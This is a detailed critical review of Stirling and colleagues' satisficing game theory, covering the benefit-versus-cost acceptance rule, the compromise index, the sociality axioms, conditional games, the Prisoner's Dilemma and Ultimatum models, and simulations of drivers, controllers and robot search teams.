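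For agent 1, u has a selectability of 0.28 + 0.40 = 0.68 and a rejectability of 0.60, so the agent accepts u at b = 1. It rejects u′, which has a selectability of 0.32 and a rejectability of 0.40. Agent 2 accepts v (0.58 and 0.50) and rejects v′ (0.42 and 0.50). Although the agents individually accept only u and v, the group rejects (u, v) because the pair's joint selectability, 0.28, is less than its joint rejectability, 0.30. The group accepts (u, v′) and (u′, v) instead.

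If everyone lowers b to about 0.933, the group accepts (u, v) as a compromise. Stirling and colleagues use the size of this reduction to measure how much the agents have to compromise.

However, both agents still accept only their original option, so the concession comes entirely from the group's standard. The compromise, (u, v), is also a poor one for the group. The combination (u′, v) has more benefit at a lower cost, and (u, v′) has more benefit at the same cost. Both therefore dominate (u, v), so it is not a satisficing equilibrium on the group's scores. Archibald and colleagues later defined an "optimal compromise" as one that no other combination dominates. To reach one here, the agents have to lower b to 0.84, when agent 2 accepts v′ and (u, v′) becomes available.

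The outcome also depends on who lowers b. Archibald and colleagues let each agent have its own b, separate from the group's. The result is (u, v) if only the group lowers its b, to 0.933; (u, v′) if only agent 2 does, to 0.84; and (u′, v) if only agent 1 does, to 0.8. The b that each party is willing to accept therefore works as a form of bargaining power, and somebody has to decide how to distribute it.

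Stirling and Moon add that some value of b between 0 and 1 always produces a compromise, because at b = 0 the rule requires only that pS be at least zero. That is always true, so every agent and the group accept every option. But an agent with b = 0 ignores costs and will accept even options with no benefit.

A better guarantee is that at least one combination passes every test when b = 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of agents. Any combination that fails the group's test has a selectability below b times its rejectability. Since the rejectabilities sum to 1, all such combinations together have a selectability below b. The same is true of the combinations that any one agent refuses. There are N agents and one group test, so the combinations that fail at least one test have a total selectability below (N + 1)·b, which is 1 for this value of b. The selectabilities of all combinations sum to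 1, so they cannot all fail.

Two agents can therefore always find a compromise at b = 1/3, and ten agents at b = 1/11. These standards are low, since at b = 1/3 an agent accepts an option even if its share of the total cost is three times its share of the total benefit. Agents can often compromise at a higher b. The deadlocked robots do so at about b = 0.79, where robot 1 becomes willing to go while robot 2 waits.

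Archibald and colleagues have each agent reduce its b in small steps until a compromise appears. An agent can set a minimum b. If it reaches that minimum before a compromise appears, the others may still be able to produce one by lowering their own b further. If they cannot, the group is at an impasse, though some members may break away and negotiate among themselves.

### The four axioms and the sociality theorem

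So far, the main reason for representing preferences as probabilities has been convenience. Archibald and colleagues try to justify this representation with four axioms about groups whose members have some interests in common and others in conflict.

1. Conditional preferences: a group or agent may let its preferences depend on those of others.
2. Endogeny: any preferences of the whole society must come from interactions among its members, and nobody may impose them from outside.
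3. Framing invariance: two ways of describing the society with exactly the same information must lead to the same decisions.
4. Social coherence: no member or subgroup should have to sacrifice its own welfare in every situation for the society to benefit.

Archibald and colleagues then consider a "social utility", a score that is higher for options a group prefers. Suppose one group gives option A a score x, and a second group gives option B a conditional score y, supposing that the first group favours A. A function F must combine x and y into a joint score for the two groups. Their sociality theorem states that the scores must be mass functions and that F must multiply them, so F(x, y) = x·y, which is the chain rule of probability.

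The proof follows one that the physicist Richard Cox gave for probability. With three groups, we can combine the first two and then add the third, or combine the last two and then add the first. Framing invariance requires both routes to give the same answer, so

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

If F is differentiable, every solution has the form f(F(x, y)) = f(x)·f(y) for some increasing function f, so the scores multiply once we rescale them with f. Archibald and colleagues choose the simplest case, f(x) = x, and argue that this loses no generality.

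### How plausible are the axioms?

The first axiom only permits something, and it is easy to accept for both people and machines. The endogeny axiom is more restrictive, and Archibald and colleagues concede that it assumes more autonomy than many applications need. A team of search robots exists because somebody wants an area searched, and it seems natural for that person to give the team a goal. In their own search simulation, they chose the group's goals themselves, scoring its moves with formulas for the places it can reach and whether it stays in radio contact.

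Framing invariance raises the hardest problem, because in probability theory, if x depends on y, then y depends on x. In the door example, the designer made robot 1 defer to robot 2 and wrote nothing about robot 2 deferring to robot 1. But when robot 2 puts 0.8 on going, the joint scores imply that robot 2 has a conditional preference too. It puts 1 on going if robot 1 favours waiting, but only 0.08/0.28, or about 0.29, if robot 1 favours going. If robot 2 stuck to 0.8 in both cases, it would be independent of robot 1, and then robot 1 could not depend on robot 2 either.

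Stirling and Felin (2013), in *Game Theory, Conditional Preferences, and Social Influence*, illustrate this difficulty with a manager and an employee who adjusts to what the manager wants. Framing invariance requires that we could also describe the pair the other way round, with a manager who adjusts to the employee. If the manager would never consider the employee's opinion, no such description exists. They call framing invariance "a strong condition" and say that modellers have to justify it in each case. They add that the reverse description only has to exist in principle, and that the condition is reasonable where people are trying to coordinate or compromise.

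A designer can still program one-way deference and get usable scores. But the joint function then no longer describes what both agents would want under every supposition, and the theorem does not justify using it. This matters because one-way deference is common in workplaces and in teams of vehicles with a leader.

Social coherence is a much weaker condition. It requires only that if an agent prefers one option to another, the larger group shares that preference for at least one choice by the others. The group could overrule an agent in 99 situations out of 100 without violating the axiom. But a designer might not want the axiom to hold for every agent. If a faulty sensor makes a robot prefer driving into walls, the rest of the team should overrule it every time.

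Stirling and Felin (2016), in *Satisficing, preferences, and social interaction*, offer another argument for the probability rules. They call an agent subjugated if every joint outcome containing its favourite option ranks below the corresponding outcomes without it. They argue that subjugation has the same mathematical structure as a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. A gambler can avoid a Dutch book only by having beliefs that obey the laws of probability, so they conclude that preferences must obey the same laws to avoid subjugation.

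Their proof assumes that if a gambler bets on the event they think is most likely, a fair price for a one-dollar bet is more than 50 cents. This may be false when there are more than two possible events. The most likely of four might have a probability of only 0.3, which makes the fair price 30 cents. Avoiding subjugation also does not require multiplication. We can instead add one agent's score to another's conditional score. Conditional scores sum to 1 under every supposition, so an option that the first agent likes more has a higher total across the second agent's choices, and the group cannot rank it lower for every one of those choices.

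Another gap between the sociality theorem and the acceptance rule is that a social utility only has to put options in the right order, while acceptance depends on the exact numbers. Suppose two options have selectabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for an agent, and rejectabilities of 0.5 each. At b = 0.7, both pass. If we square the selectabilities and rescale them to sum to 1, they become about 0.69 and 0.31. The order is the same and the scores still form a mass function, but the second option now fails. The axioms do not determine which set of numbers to use.

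The requirement that scores sum to 1 also has weak support in the proof. Cox's argument shows that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1. Archibald and colleagues replace the negation with the rest of the society, and write that a group's scores and everyone else's scores together sum to 1. But by their own theorem, each of these sets sums to 1 separately, so the total is 2. In their 2013 paper, Stirling and Felin simply rescale the utilities so that they sum to 1. This is a reasonable engineering convention, but it affects which options pass the acceptance rule.

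### Conditional game theory

Stirling developed conditional preferences into a separate theory, conditional game theory, in *Theory of Conditional Games* (2012) and *Theory of Social Choice on Networks* (2016). Each player has a single payoff function, as in ordinary game theory, but the payoffs may depend on what other players want.

The players also form preferences about combinations of everyone's actions. In Stirling and Felin's example, the manager and employee each have two possible actions, so there are four possible outcomes. The employee considers which outcomes they would prefer if the manager most wanted the first outcome, then does the same for each of the other three. This gives the employee four sets of conditional payoffs, which they can work out without knowing what the manager actually wants.

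Stirling and Tummolini (2018), in *Conditional Game Theory as a Model for Coordinated Decision Making*, divide the method into three steps. In the first, socialization, each player sets payoffs that depend on the wishes of the players who influence them. In the second, diffusion, the modeller uses the chain rule to multiply these payoffs into a single function for the group, which scores every combination of the outcomes the players might each favour. In the third, deduction, the modeller keeps only each player's preference about their own action and sums over the rest. The result is a score for how well each combination of actions fits together, and a further sum gives a payoff for each player.

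Stirling and Tummolini use the example of two people approaching a doorway from opposite directions to illustrate what the group's function measures. The two can pass each other if both keep to their right or both to their left. If one wants both to keep left and the other wants both to keep right, they disagree about the side but agree that they should cooperate. The function should therefore score this case higher than one in which the first person wants to cooperate and the second wants to block the way. It should score the case in which both want to keep left highest of the three.

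This function can be much larger than the interdependence function. With m options and N players there are m^N outcomes, and each player might favour any of them, so the function has m^(N²) entries. The two functions are the same size for two players, but with five players and four options each, this one has 4²⁵ entries, or about 10¹⁵. As before, a network with few connections greatly reduces the number of payoffs to specify.

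The early versions did not allow influence to run in a loop, so two players could not each adjust to the other. *Modeling norm-governed communities with conditional games* (Ross, Stirling and Tummolini, 2024) reports that Stirling and the philosopher and economist Don Ross removed this restriction in 2021 using the mathematics of Markov chains, which describes how a system settles down when the same kind of change happens repeatedly. Removing it helps in modeling workplaces and friendships, where influence rarely runs only one way. A 2023 extension added a model of choice under uncertainty in which people give extra weight to particularly good or bad outcomes.

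Conditional game theory keeps the mass functions, conditional preferences, chain rule and summing out from the original two-score rule, but its main version has no rejectability, boldness index or acceptance rule. Once the modeller has calculated the players' payoffs, Ross and colleagues solve the game with standard methods such as Nash equilibrium. If no player influences another, the theory reduces to ordinary game theory. Ross and Stirling (2020), in *Economics, social neuroscience, and mindshaping*, present this continuity as an advantage because economists can keep the solution concepts they already use.

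Stirling continued to write about satisficing, and both books have a chapter on it. There he argues that optimization is mainly a concept for individuals. To optimize, a group would have to act as a single agent, and Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that the members' preferences generally can't be combined into preferences for such an agent. In their 2016 paper, Stirling and Felin combine the two lines of work under the name "neo-satisficing". They model the trade-off between saving resources and avoiding failure, and let the agents' preferences depend on one another.

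The two halves of a satisficing game, conditional preferences and the acceptance rule, can therefore be used separately. A designer can use conditional preferences to work out what each agent wants and then let the agents maximize, as players in the later theory do, or apply the acceptance rule to scores from any other source. Stirling and Moon's complaint that agents could not respond to one another's preferences is a reason to adopt conditional preferences but not to stop maximizing.

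*Mindshaping and strategic learning* (2025) describes conditional game theory as a method first developed for distributed control in robots and now extended to human relationships. Mindshaping is a term from cognitive science for the ways people influence one another's beliefs and preferences, as opposed to guessing what they are. Ross and Stirling (2025), in *Mindshaping, conditional games, and the Harsanyi Doctrine*, use conditional game theory to help players find a correlated equilibrium, in which they coordinate by following a shared signal and nobody gains by ignoring it.

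## What does the theory say about the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Ultimatum game?

Stirling and colleagues applied the acceptance rule to the Prisoner's Dilemma in 2002, and Archibald and colleagues applied it to the Ultimatum game in 2008. In the Ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. Standard game theory predicts selfish play in both games if the players care only about their own payoffs, but people in experiments often play differently.

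### Scoring the Prisoner's Dilemma

In experiments, people who play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, without communicating, cooperate fairly often. Stirling and colleagues infer that some players care about the group as well as themselves. In their model, each prisoner mainly wants to get out of jail quickly, but counts it against a choice if it makes things harder for the other prisoner. Selectability therefore represents short individual sentences, and rejectability represents long sentences for the pair.

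Two numbers describe the prisoners' attitudes. The dissociation index δ is the joint rejectability of both stonewalling. When δ is close to 1, the prisoners act independently and are unlikely to coordinate. The vulnerability index ν is the joint rejectability of both confessing. When ν is close to 1, each prisoner will risk a long sentence in the hope that both get a short one. The two indices sum to at most 1. The two outcomes in which only one prisoner confesses share the remainder equally, because the sentences do not depend on who the prisoners are.

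Stirling and colleagues find the selectabilities by supposing that the pair puts its whole unit of rejectability on one joint choice and asking which joint choice the pair would then favour.

| If the pair rejects | it favours, with a conditional selectability of 1 |
|---|---|
| both stonewalling | both confessing |
| only X1 confessing | both confessing |
| only X2 confessing | both confessing |
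| both confessing | both stonewalling |

All the other conditional selectabilities are 0. The chain rule then weights each row by its rejectability. Only the last row favours mutual stonewalling, so pS(both stonewall) = ν. The other three rows favour mutual confession, so

pS(both confess) = δ + (1 − δ − ν)/2 + (1 − δ − ν)/2 = 1 − ν.

The group's scores are therefore as follows.

| Joint choice | pS | pR |
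|---|---|---|
| Both stonewall | ν | δ |
| Only X1 confesses | 0 | (1 − δ − ν)/2 |
| Only X2 confesses | 0 | (1 − δ − ν)/2 |
| Both confess | 1 − ν | ν |

At b = 1, the group accepts mutual stonewalling if ν ≥ δ and mutual confession if 1 − ν ≥ ν, that is, if ν ≤ 1/2. It rejects the two mixed outcomes if δ + ν < 1.

A single prisoner's scores come from adding up the rows that contain each option. Stonewalling has a selectability of ν and a rejectability of δ + (1 − δ − ν)/2, or (1 + δ − ν)/2. A prisoner therefore accepts it at b = 1 if

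ν ≥ (1 + δ − ν)/2, or ν ≥ (1 + δ)/3.

Confessing passes if ν ≤ (1 + δ)/3, so except in a tie each prisoner accepts exactly one option.

### When the group and the prisoners disagree

If δ is 0.2, a prisoner needs a ν of at least 0.4 to accept stonewalling. The next table compares a ν of 0.3 with a ν of 0.45.

| | pS and pR at ν = 0.3 | pS and pR at ν = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Group: both stonewall | 0.30 and 0.20 | 0.45 and 0.20 |
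| Group: both confess | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| Group: each mixed outcome | 0 and 0.25 | 0 and 0.175 |
| One prisoner: stonewall | 0.30 and 0.45 | 0.45 and 0.375 |
| One prisoner: confess | 0.70 and 0.55 | 0.55 and 0.625 |

With δ at 0.2, the group accepts both mutual stonewalling and mutual confession when ν is 0.3 or 0.45. The individual scores narrow this to one option, since each prisoner accepts only confessing at ν = 0.3 and only stonewalling at ν = 0.45. When ν is below 0.2, the group and the prisoners accept only confession, and when ν is above 0.5, they accept only stonewalling.

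If we looked only at the group's scores, we would need a tie-breaker for the middle range. Stirling and colleagues point out that mutual confession has the higher selectability in that range, which suits a pair that puts individual interests first, while mutual stonewalling has the lower rejectability, which suits a pair that puts the group first.

The prisoners can also lower b. At ν = 0.3, the ratio of selectability to rejectability for stonewalling is 0.30/0.45, so each prisoner accepts it once b falls to 2/3. But each still accepts confessing. Since they cannot communicate, one may stonewall while the other confesses, and the group rejects that outcome at any b above zero.

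The prisoners do not always need exact values for the indices. If they know only that ν is smaller than δ, they can conclude that confession is the only acceptable choice for the group and for each of them. Stirling and colleagues also suggest treating the indices as random and averaging over them, or giving each index a range and planning for the worst case.

Mutual confession, standard game theory's answer, appears as a special case when δ = 1 and ν = 0. The mixed outcomes then have zero benefit and zero cost, so they also pass the acceptance rule, which allows ties. The dominance test removes them because mutual confession has a benefit (selectability) of 1 at the same zero cost.

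### Scoring the Ultimatum game

In the Ultimatum game, a responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, since refusing leaves both players with nothing. A proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible. *Equilibrium Play in Voluntary Ultimatum Games* reports that this prediction "failed massively" in the standard versions of the game. According to Capraro (2018), in *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game*, proposers in experiments tend to make fair offers and responders tend to refuse unfair ones, contrary to the theory's assumption of self-interest.

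Archibald and colleagues use a smaller version of the game, in which the proposer can make only a high offer, of up to half the money, or a much lower one. Their model also has two indices, each between 0 and 1. The intemperance index τ measures the proposer's greed. A proposer with τ = 1 is extremely greedy, and one with τ near 1/2 is willing to hold back. The indignation index, η, measures how easily the responder takes offence. (Archibald and colleagues write it as δ, the letter that stands for dissociation in the 2002 paper.)

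For the proposer, success means getting as much of the money as possible, so the high offer has a selectability of 1 − τ and the low offer τ. The cost depends on whether the players get any money at all. A low offer to an indignant responder is likely to leave them with none, so the high offer has a rejectability of τ(1 − η) and the low offer has the rest. At b = 1, the proposer accepts making the high offer if

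1 − τ ≥ τ(1 − η), or τ ≤ 1/(2 − η).

When η = 0, only a proposer with a τ of 1/2 or less makes the high offer, but as η approaches 1, even a very greedy proposer does. Archibald and colleagues do not try to separate the possible motives for a low τ, which include kindness, a dislike of inequality and fear of refusal. But fear of refusal also enters the cost score through η, so the proposer has to know how easily the responder takes offence.

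The responder's scores depend on which offer the proposer favours.

| If the proposer favours | pS of accepting | pS of refusing | pR of accepting | pR of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the high offer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| the low offer | 1 − η | η | η | 1 − η |

The proposer puts τ on the low offer, so the responder's overall selectability is τη for refusing and 1 − τη for accepting. The rejectability is 1 − τη for refusing and τη for accepting. The responder therefore accepts at b = 1 if τη ≤ 1/2.

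This makes the responder's cost scores redundant, because the rejectability of one option equals the selectability of the other. Archibald and colleagues' own assumption about single agents was meant to prevent this. The scores also don't fit the definition of cost as leaving without money, since an indignant responder attaches a cost to accepting an offer that pays.

### What offers result, and how they compare with experiments

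Four pairs of values show the possible results at b = 1, including any compromise between the group's scores and the players' own.

| τ | η | Proposer | Responder | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | low offer | accepts | low offer, accepted |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | high offer | accepts | high offer, accepted |
| 0.95 | 0.7 | low offer | refuses | low offer, refused |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | high offer | refuses | none |

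In the third row, an outcome that leaves both players with nothing is jointly satisficing under the group's scores. Archibald and colleagues call such a group dysfunctional, and add that a jointly satisficing set is a mathematical result that need not have an obvious practical meaning.

The last row is odd because the responder refuses a high offer even though their conditional selectability for accepting one is 1. This happens because the overall scores average over what the proposer favours, and this proposer puts 0.8 on the low offer, making the high offer for fear of refusal. Archibald and colleagues attribute the result to unreasonable indignation. But in the real game the responder sees the offer before answering. Using the conditional scores for the offer actually made would remove the odd case, since the responder would then accept every high offer, and accept a low one when η is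 1/2 or less.

Archibald and colleagues describe their results as consistent with experimental data, and the model does allow fair offers and refusals of unfair ones. However, they do not estimate τ or η from anyone's behaviour, and they say they do not claim to represent how people behave. Some pair of values produces each of the four combinations of offer and response, so the model would have been consistent with almost any result. It also can't predict how large an offer has to be, because the calculation doesn't use the sizes of the two offers. The scores would be the same whether the low offer was 1 per cent of the money or 20 per cent.

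### Is cooperation built in?

The 2002 model has the same gap, because it uses the lengths of the prison sentences only to justify treating the prisoners alike. If the sentence for mutual confession rose from two years to twenty, nothing in the formulas would change unless the modeller chose new values for δ and ν. Cooperation follows from a high ν, which is the weight the modeller puts on avoiding mutual confession.

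The definitions suggest a way to calculate the indices. Suppose that both prisoners get one year if they stonewall and five years if they confess, while a lone confessor goes free and the other gets ten years. The pair's total is 2 years for mutual stonewalling and 10 years for each of the other three outcomes. If we scale these totals to sum to 1, δ is about 0.06 and ν about 0.31. Each prisoner confesses, because stonewalling needs a ν of about 0.35. If mutual confession instead brings eight years each, δ is about 0.05 and ν about 0.42, so each prisoner stonewalls. The prisoners switch when the sentence for mutual confession is exactly six years each. Calculating the indices this way would let the theory predict choices from the prison sentences, but Stirling and colleagues do not develop such a version.

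The conditional table also contains assumptions that are easy to miss. A prisoner does best by confessing while the other stonewalls, and this temptation creates the dilemma. Yet the table gives that outcome no selectability, even though success is supposed to mean a short individual sentence. Stirling and colleagues regard the entries as obvious, and explain in a note that with only two options each, rejecting one implies selecting the other. By that reasoning, if X1 rejects stonewalling and X2 rejects confessing, the pair should favour X1 confessing and X2 stonewalling, but their table has both confessing.

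Following the note's reasoning would change the results. Mutual confession would have a selectability of δ, mutual stonewalling would still have ν, and each mixed outcome would have (1 − δ − ν)/2. A prisoner would then accept stonewalling whenever ν ≥ δ. With δ = 0.2 and ν = 0.3, both prisoners would stonewall, whereas under the published table both confess. In his review of Stirling's book, Andrew noted that the approach needs "many rather arbitrary choices by the analyst". He also reported Stirling's answer that such choices are unavoidable when modelling a process that nobody understands well, and that standard game theory is no better.

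The model also uses a single pair of indices to describe both prisoners. This gives them identical scores, so the model cannot represent a trusting prisoner who meets a selfish one. If 40 per cent of people stonewall and an experimenter pairs people at random, about 48 per cent of pairs will contain one person who stonewalls and one who confesses. The model would need separate indices for each prisoner to reproduce this.

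### Has the game been changed?

In standard game theory, prisoners who care about each other's sentences are no longer playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Stirling and Felin quote the economist John Harsanyi, who held that the payoffs already include everything the players value, so each player cares only about maximizing their own payoff.

Stirling and colleagues accept that this follows in standard theory, but reply that dispositions belong in the model from the start. They note that someone invented the story of the two prisoners to fit an existing matrix, and take this as a sign that many game theorists regard the matrix as the real game and the story as decoration. Stirling and Felin add that if the model leaves out social context, analysts have to bring in psychology afterwards to explain why people did not behave as predicted.

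This is a good argument for modelling dispositions, but Harsanyi's approach models them too. The disagreement is about whether to put them in each player's payoffs or in a joint function of benefits and costs. Archibald and colleagues say that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt changed the Ultimatum game by giving the players new utility functions. But Archibald and colleagues begin their own analysis by replacing the payoff matrix with a social utility function, which seems just as large a change. They also quote Amartya Sen's warning that one can define a person's interests so that every act appears to serve them. The same warning applies to τ and η unless somebody measures them separately from the behaviour they are meant to explain.

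Archibald and colleagues have a better case when they say that their players' preferences are conditional. Their responder wants to refuse only to the extent that the proposer favours the low offer, and is not spiteful in general. A utility that depends only on how much money each player gets can't express this. The 2002 model makes less use of conditional preferences, since its conditional scores link the pair's benefits to the pair's costs and don't describe how one prisoner responds to the other.

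### Social-preference models

Economists had already explained cooperation and fair offers with social-preference models, in which players maximize a utility that includes other people's results. Suppose each prisoner in the Prisoner's Dilemma counts a year of the other's sentence as a fraction a of a year of their own. With the first set of sentences above (one year each, five years each, or none for one prisoner and ten for the other), a prisoner counts the outcomes as the following numbers of years.

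| | Other stonewalls | Other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stonewall | 1 + a | 10 |
| Confess | 10a | 5 + 5a |

Whatever the other prisoner does, confessing is better if a is below 1/9, and stonewalling is better if a is above 1. Between those values, each prisoner does best by matching the other, so mutual stonewalling and mutual confession are both Nash equilibria. These three ranges resemble the three possible results in the satisficing version, where the group accepts only confession, only stonewalling, or both. In this model, though, the prison sentences determine the boundaries of the ranges.

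Fehr and Schmidt's model does something similar for the Ultimatum game. A player's utility is their own money minus α times the amount they are behind the other player, or β times the amount they are ahead. Suppose the low offer is a tenth of the money. Accepting it leaves the responder with 0.1 and the proposer with 0.9, so it is worth 0.1 − 0.8α to the responder. Refusing is worth 0, so the responder refuses if α is above 0.125. If the low offer is three-tenths, accepting is worth 0.3 − 0.4α, and the responder refuses only if α is above 0.75. A proposer who expects the responder to refuse the low offer will offer half, and so will one whose own β is above 1/2.

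This model therefore predicts fair offers, refusals of unfair ones, and fewer refusals as the low offer rises. But if the proposer knows the responder's α and can offer an equal split, the model predicts no refusals, because the proposer would avoid an offer that will fail. It can explain the refusals that occur in experiments only if proposers are unsure of the responder's α. By contrast, the satisficing model allows refusals even when the proposer knows η, since a greedy enough proposer finds the low offer worth its risk.

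Later work by the same group weakens the link between these results and the acceptance rule. In 2013 Stirling and Felin analysed the Ultimatum game again with an intemperance index and an indignation index, but this time they used conditional game theory, which has no cost scores. They looked for the outcome that was best for the group and the action that was best for each player. The results again depended on the two indices. The group's preferences and the players' preferences agreed for some values and conflicted for others. Conditional preferences and maximization were enough to produce this dependence.

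### What data could tell the two apart?

People's choices in these two games can't show whether they satisfice in Stirling's sense or maximize. Selectability and rejectability each sum to 1 across the options, so with two options and b = 1, a player's net scores (pS − pR) sum to zero. Unless both scores are zero, the option with the positive score passes and the other fails, so a maximizer whose utility is pS − pR would make the same choice. At a lower b both options may pass, but then the rule does not predict which one the player will take.

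An Ultimatum game with many offers would be more informative. Suppose offers of 30, 40 and 50 per cent all pass for some proposer. If the proposer picks among them arbitrarily, their offers over many rounds should be spread across all three, and making one slightly better should have no effect. A maximizer should settle on one offer, and even one who makes occasional mistakes should choose the better offers more often. The test would not work on a satisficer who always picks the passing offer with the highest net score, which the theory also allows.

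Researchers could also estimate the indices in one game and use them to predict behaviour in another. In Capraro's version of the Ultimatum game, the responder has a minimum acceptable offer. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a responder who refuses everything below a quarter of the money has an α of 1/2, and researchers can use this value to predict behaviour in other games. They can't test τ and η this way until they have a rule connecting these indices to amounts of money.

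The odd case where the responder refuses a high offer suggests an experiment on conditional preferences. A responder could receive an equal split from a proposer who had wanted to offer much less but feared a refusal. In Fehr and Schmidt's model the responder accepts, because an equal split involves no inequality, whereas in the satisficing model a sufficiently indignant responder refuses. A refusal would be evidence that people respond to what others want as well as to what they do, but not evidence against maximizing, since, as Stirling and Felin acknowledge, behavioural game theorists already have models in which players care about one another's intentions.

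To find out whether people compare each option's benefit with its cost, researchers would probably have to study how people make decisions. Hertwig, Fischbacher and Bruhin (2012), in *Simple Heuristics in a Social Game*, criticize social-preference models for concentrating on behaviour and neglecting the thinking behind it. An experimenter could hide the gains and losses of each option on a screen and record the order in which players uncover them. A player using the acceptance rule should look at both the gain and the loss of one option before moving to the next, and may stop at the first option that passes, whereas a player looking for the best option should examine all of them.

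## How well did it work in vehicles, aircraft and teams of simulated agents?

Stirling, his colleagues and several later groups tested the acceptance rule on car drivers, control systems, teams of searching robots and aircraft on crossing paths. Nearly all of the trials were computer simulations. The driving study compared the rule with what people did.

### Predicting when drivers brake

Goodrich and colleagues put people in a driving simulator with the cruise control switched on. At random intervals another vehicle cut in front, and the driver had to decide whether to brake or rely on the cruise control. The researchers wanted to see if the satisficing rule could predict that choice, and they used its unnormalized version, in which benefit and cost scores need not sum to 1.

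Goodrich and colleagues described each situation mainly with two measures. Time headway is the time the driver's car would take to cover the gap to the car in front. Time-to-contact is the time until the cars would touch if neither changed speed. A driver going 25 metres per second, 50 metres behind a car going 20, has a headway of 2 seconds and a time-to-contact of 10 seconds. They worked with the inverse of time-to-contact, here 0.1 per second, which rises as the danger becomes more urgent.

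Both scores came from the drivers' behaviour. The researchers sorted moments from the trials into normal driving and braking, then scored the option of not braking as follows.

- The benefit (accuracy) at a given inverse time-to-contact is the share of normal-driving samples in which that measure was higher. If drivers often tolerated a faster approach than the present one, carrying on scores well.
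- The cost (liability) at a given headway is the share of braking samples in which the headway was longer. If drivers often braked with more room than they have now, carrying on scores badly.

Suppose carrying on has a benefit of 0.3 and a cost of 0.9. If b is 0.53, the benefit must be at least 0.48, so the rule predicts that the driver will brake. If b is 0.20, the benefit only has to be 0.18, so the rule predicts that the driver will carry on.

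Goodrich and colleagues fitted these two values of b to the simulator data. A b of 0.20 gave the fewest total errors, while 0.53 was a compromise between total errors, false alarms and missed braking.

| Share of samples | b = 0.20 | b = 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| Braking predicted, driver carried on | 1.95% | 8.37% |
| Carrying on predicted, driver braked | 8.09% | 4.88% |
| All misclassified samples | 10.04% | 13.25% |

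The two error rates add up to the total error rate, so each is a percentage of all samples. This understates how often the rule missed braking. If braking made up 40 per cent of the samples, for example, the rule would have missed about 20 per cent of it at b = 0.20 and 12 per cent at b = 0.53.

Goodrich and colleagues ran a similar experiment with professional drivers in real cars on a closed test track, and re-estimated the scores and b from the new data. In fifty trials at various speeds, the rule gave one false alarm and missed no instances of braking. They chose b by minimizing total errors, which gave 0.21, close to the 0.20 that the same criterion had given in the simulator. They contrast the track value with 0.53 in the simulator, but that figure came from a different criterion, so their comparison understates the agreement. The cost curve changed somewhat. They attribute this partly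 to fear, since a real collision is much worse than a simulated one, and partly to uneven sampling of headways in the simulator.

The track result is encouraging, but it comes from only fifty trials. Even if the drivers braked in all of them, a rule that misses nearly 6 per cent of braking would have a one-in-twenty chance of missing none. The researchers also do not describe any test on data they had not used for fitting, or say how many drivers took part.

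The study also didn't compare the rule with a simpler predictor, such as a single limit on time-to-contact, or with a standard statistical method such as logistic regression, which could also separate braking from normal driving using the same two measures. It therefore can't show whether drivers weigh a benefit against a cost or do something else that produces a similar boundary.

The results show that the rule can fit human braking, but they don't show that a machine using it would drive well. A machine that copied the fitted boundary would also copy the drivers' mistakes, including any habit of braking late. It would also need to know how hard to brake. Goodrich and colleagues estimated when carrying on stops being acceptable, but not when braking is acceptable. Their boundary would be more directly useful for deciding when a cruise control should warn its driver.

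### Choosing actions for a control system

In their 1998 control paper, Goodrich, Stirling and Frost tried something more ambitious, which was to use the rule to choose a machine's actions. A controller measures the state of a system, such as a vehicle's position, and repeatedly picks an action to bring it closer to a target. A system is linear if its responses to separate actions add up. Engineers have standard formulas for the best controller of many linear systems, but most systems are nonlinear.

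Model predictive control is a common approach in which the controller uses a model to predict the results of whole sequences of actions. With five possible actions at each step, there are 9,765,625 ten-step sequences, so the controller can usually look only a short way ahead. In a 1998 technical report, Goodrich, Stirling and Frost combined this approach with satisficing and fuzzy logic, which allows statements to be partly true.

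A simple invented case shows how the rule can steer a system. A robot is 10 metres to one side of the line it should follow, and can move u metres towards the line in one step. Let the benefit be the reduction in its squared distance from the line, 100 − (10 − u)², or 20u − u². Let the cost be the effort of the move, u². At b = 1 the rule accepts a move if

20u − u² ≥ u²,

which is true for any u from 0 to 10. The robot never overshoots, but standing still also passes, so a robot that picked arbitrarily among acceptable moves might never reach the line.

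Now add a charge for being off the line, equal to 0.32 times the squared distance. This is 32 at the start, so the condition becomes

20u − u² ≥ u² + 32,

and the acceptable moves run from 2 to 8 metres. Because the charge shrinks in proportion to the squared distance, every acceptable move removes at least a fifth of the remaining distance, and the robot approaches the line whichever move it picks. The designer gets this guarantee from the choice of scores. The rule alone doesn't provide it.

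The same calculation works for a nonlinear system if the controller can predict where each action will lead, though finding scores that guarantee progress from every state may be hard.

Goodrich and colleagues also compare their rule with potential fields, a method of steering robots around obstacles. The designer gives the goal an attractive force and each obstacle a repulsive one, and the robot follows the combined force. Benefit in their rule corresponds to attraction, and cost to repulsion. A potential field yields a single best direction, but their rule allows every action whose benefit is high enough relative to its cost.

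### Searching as a team

Archibald and colleagues tested the multi-agent theory on a team that has to visit every point, or node, of a network while staying in radio contact. Agents can relay messages for one another, so each needs only a chain of links to the rest of the team. An agent at a node can stay there or head for a neighbouring node, and an agent between two nodes can head for either.

Each agent scores its own moves. An unvisited node gets five times the benefit of a visited one. If there are no unvisited nodes within one move, the benefit of each move is inversely proportional to the number of further steps to the nearest unvisited node. The cost depends on the distance to the closest teammate. If a move would leave an agent at distance d from that teammate, its cost is proportional to

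2 raised to the largest of 1, d/d₀ and 2d/d_max,

where d₀ is the present distance and d_max is the radio range. With a range of 2 and a teammate at distance 1, a move that keeps the distance at 1 has a cost of 2, and one that increases it to 1.5 has a cost of about 2.8. Archibald and colleagues then scale the benefits and the costs so that each set sums to 1.

The team has separate benefit and cost scores. Its benefit is the number of unvisited nodes the agents would reach plus the number of different nodes they would reach, which encourages them to spread out. Its cost is 0 if all the agents stay in contact and 1 otherwise. The team accepts every combination of moves that keeps it in contact, so contact is a fixed requirement and there is no trade-off for b to adjust.

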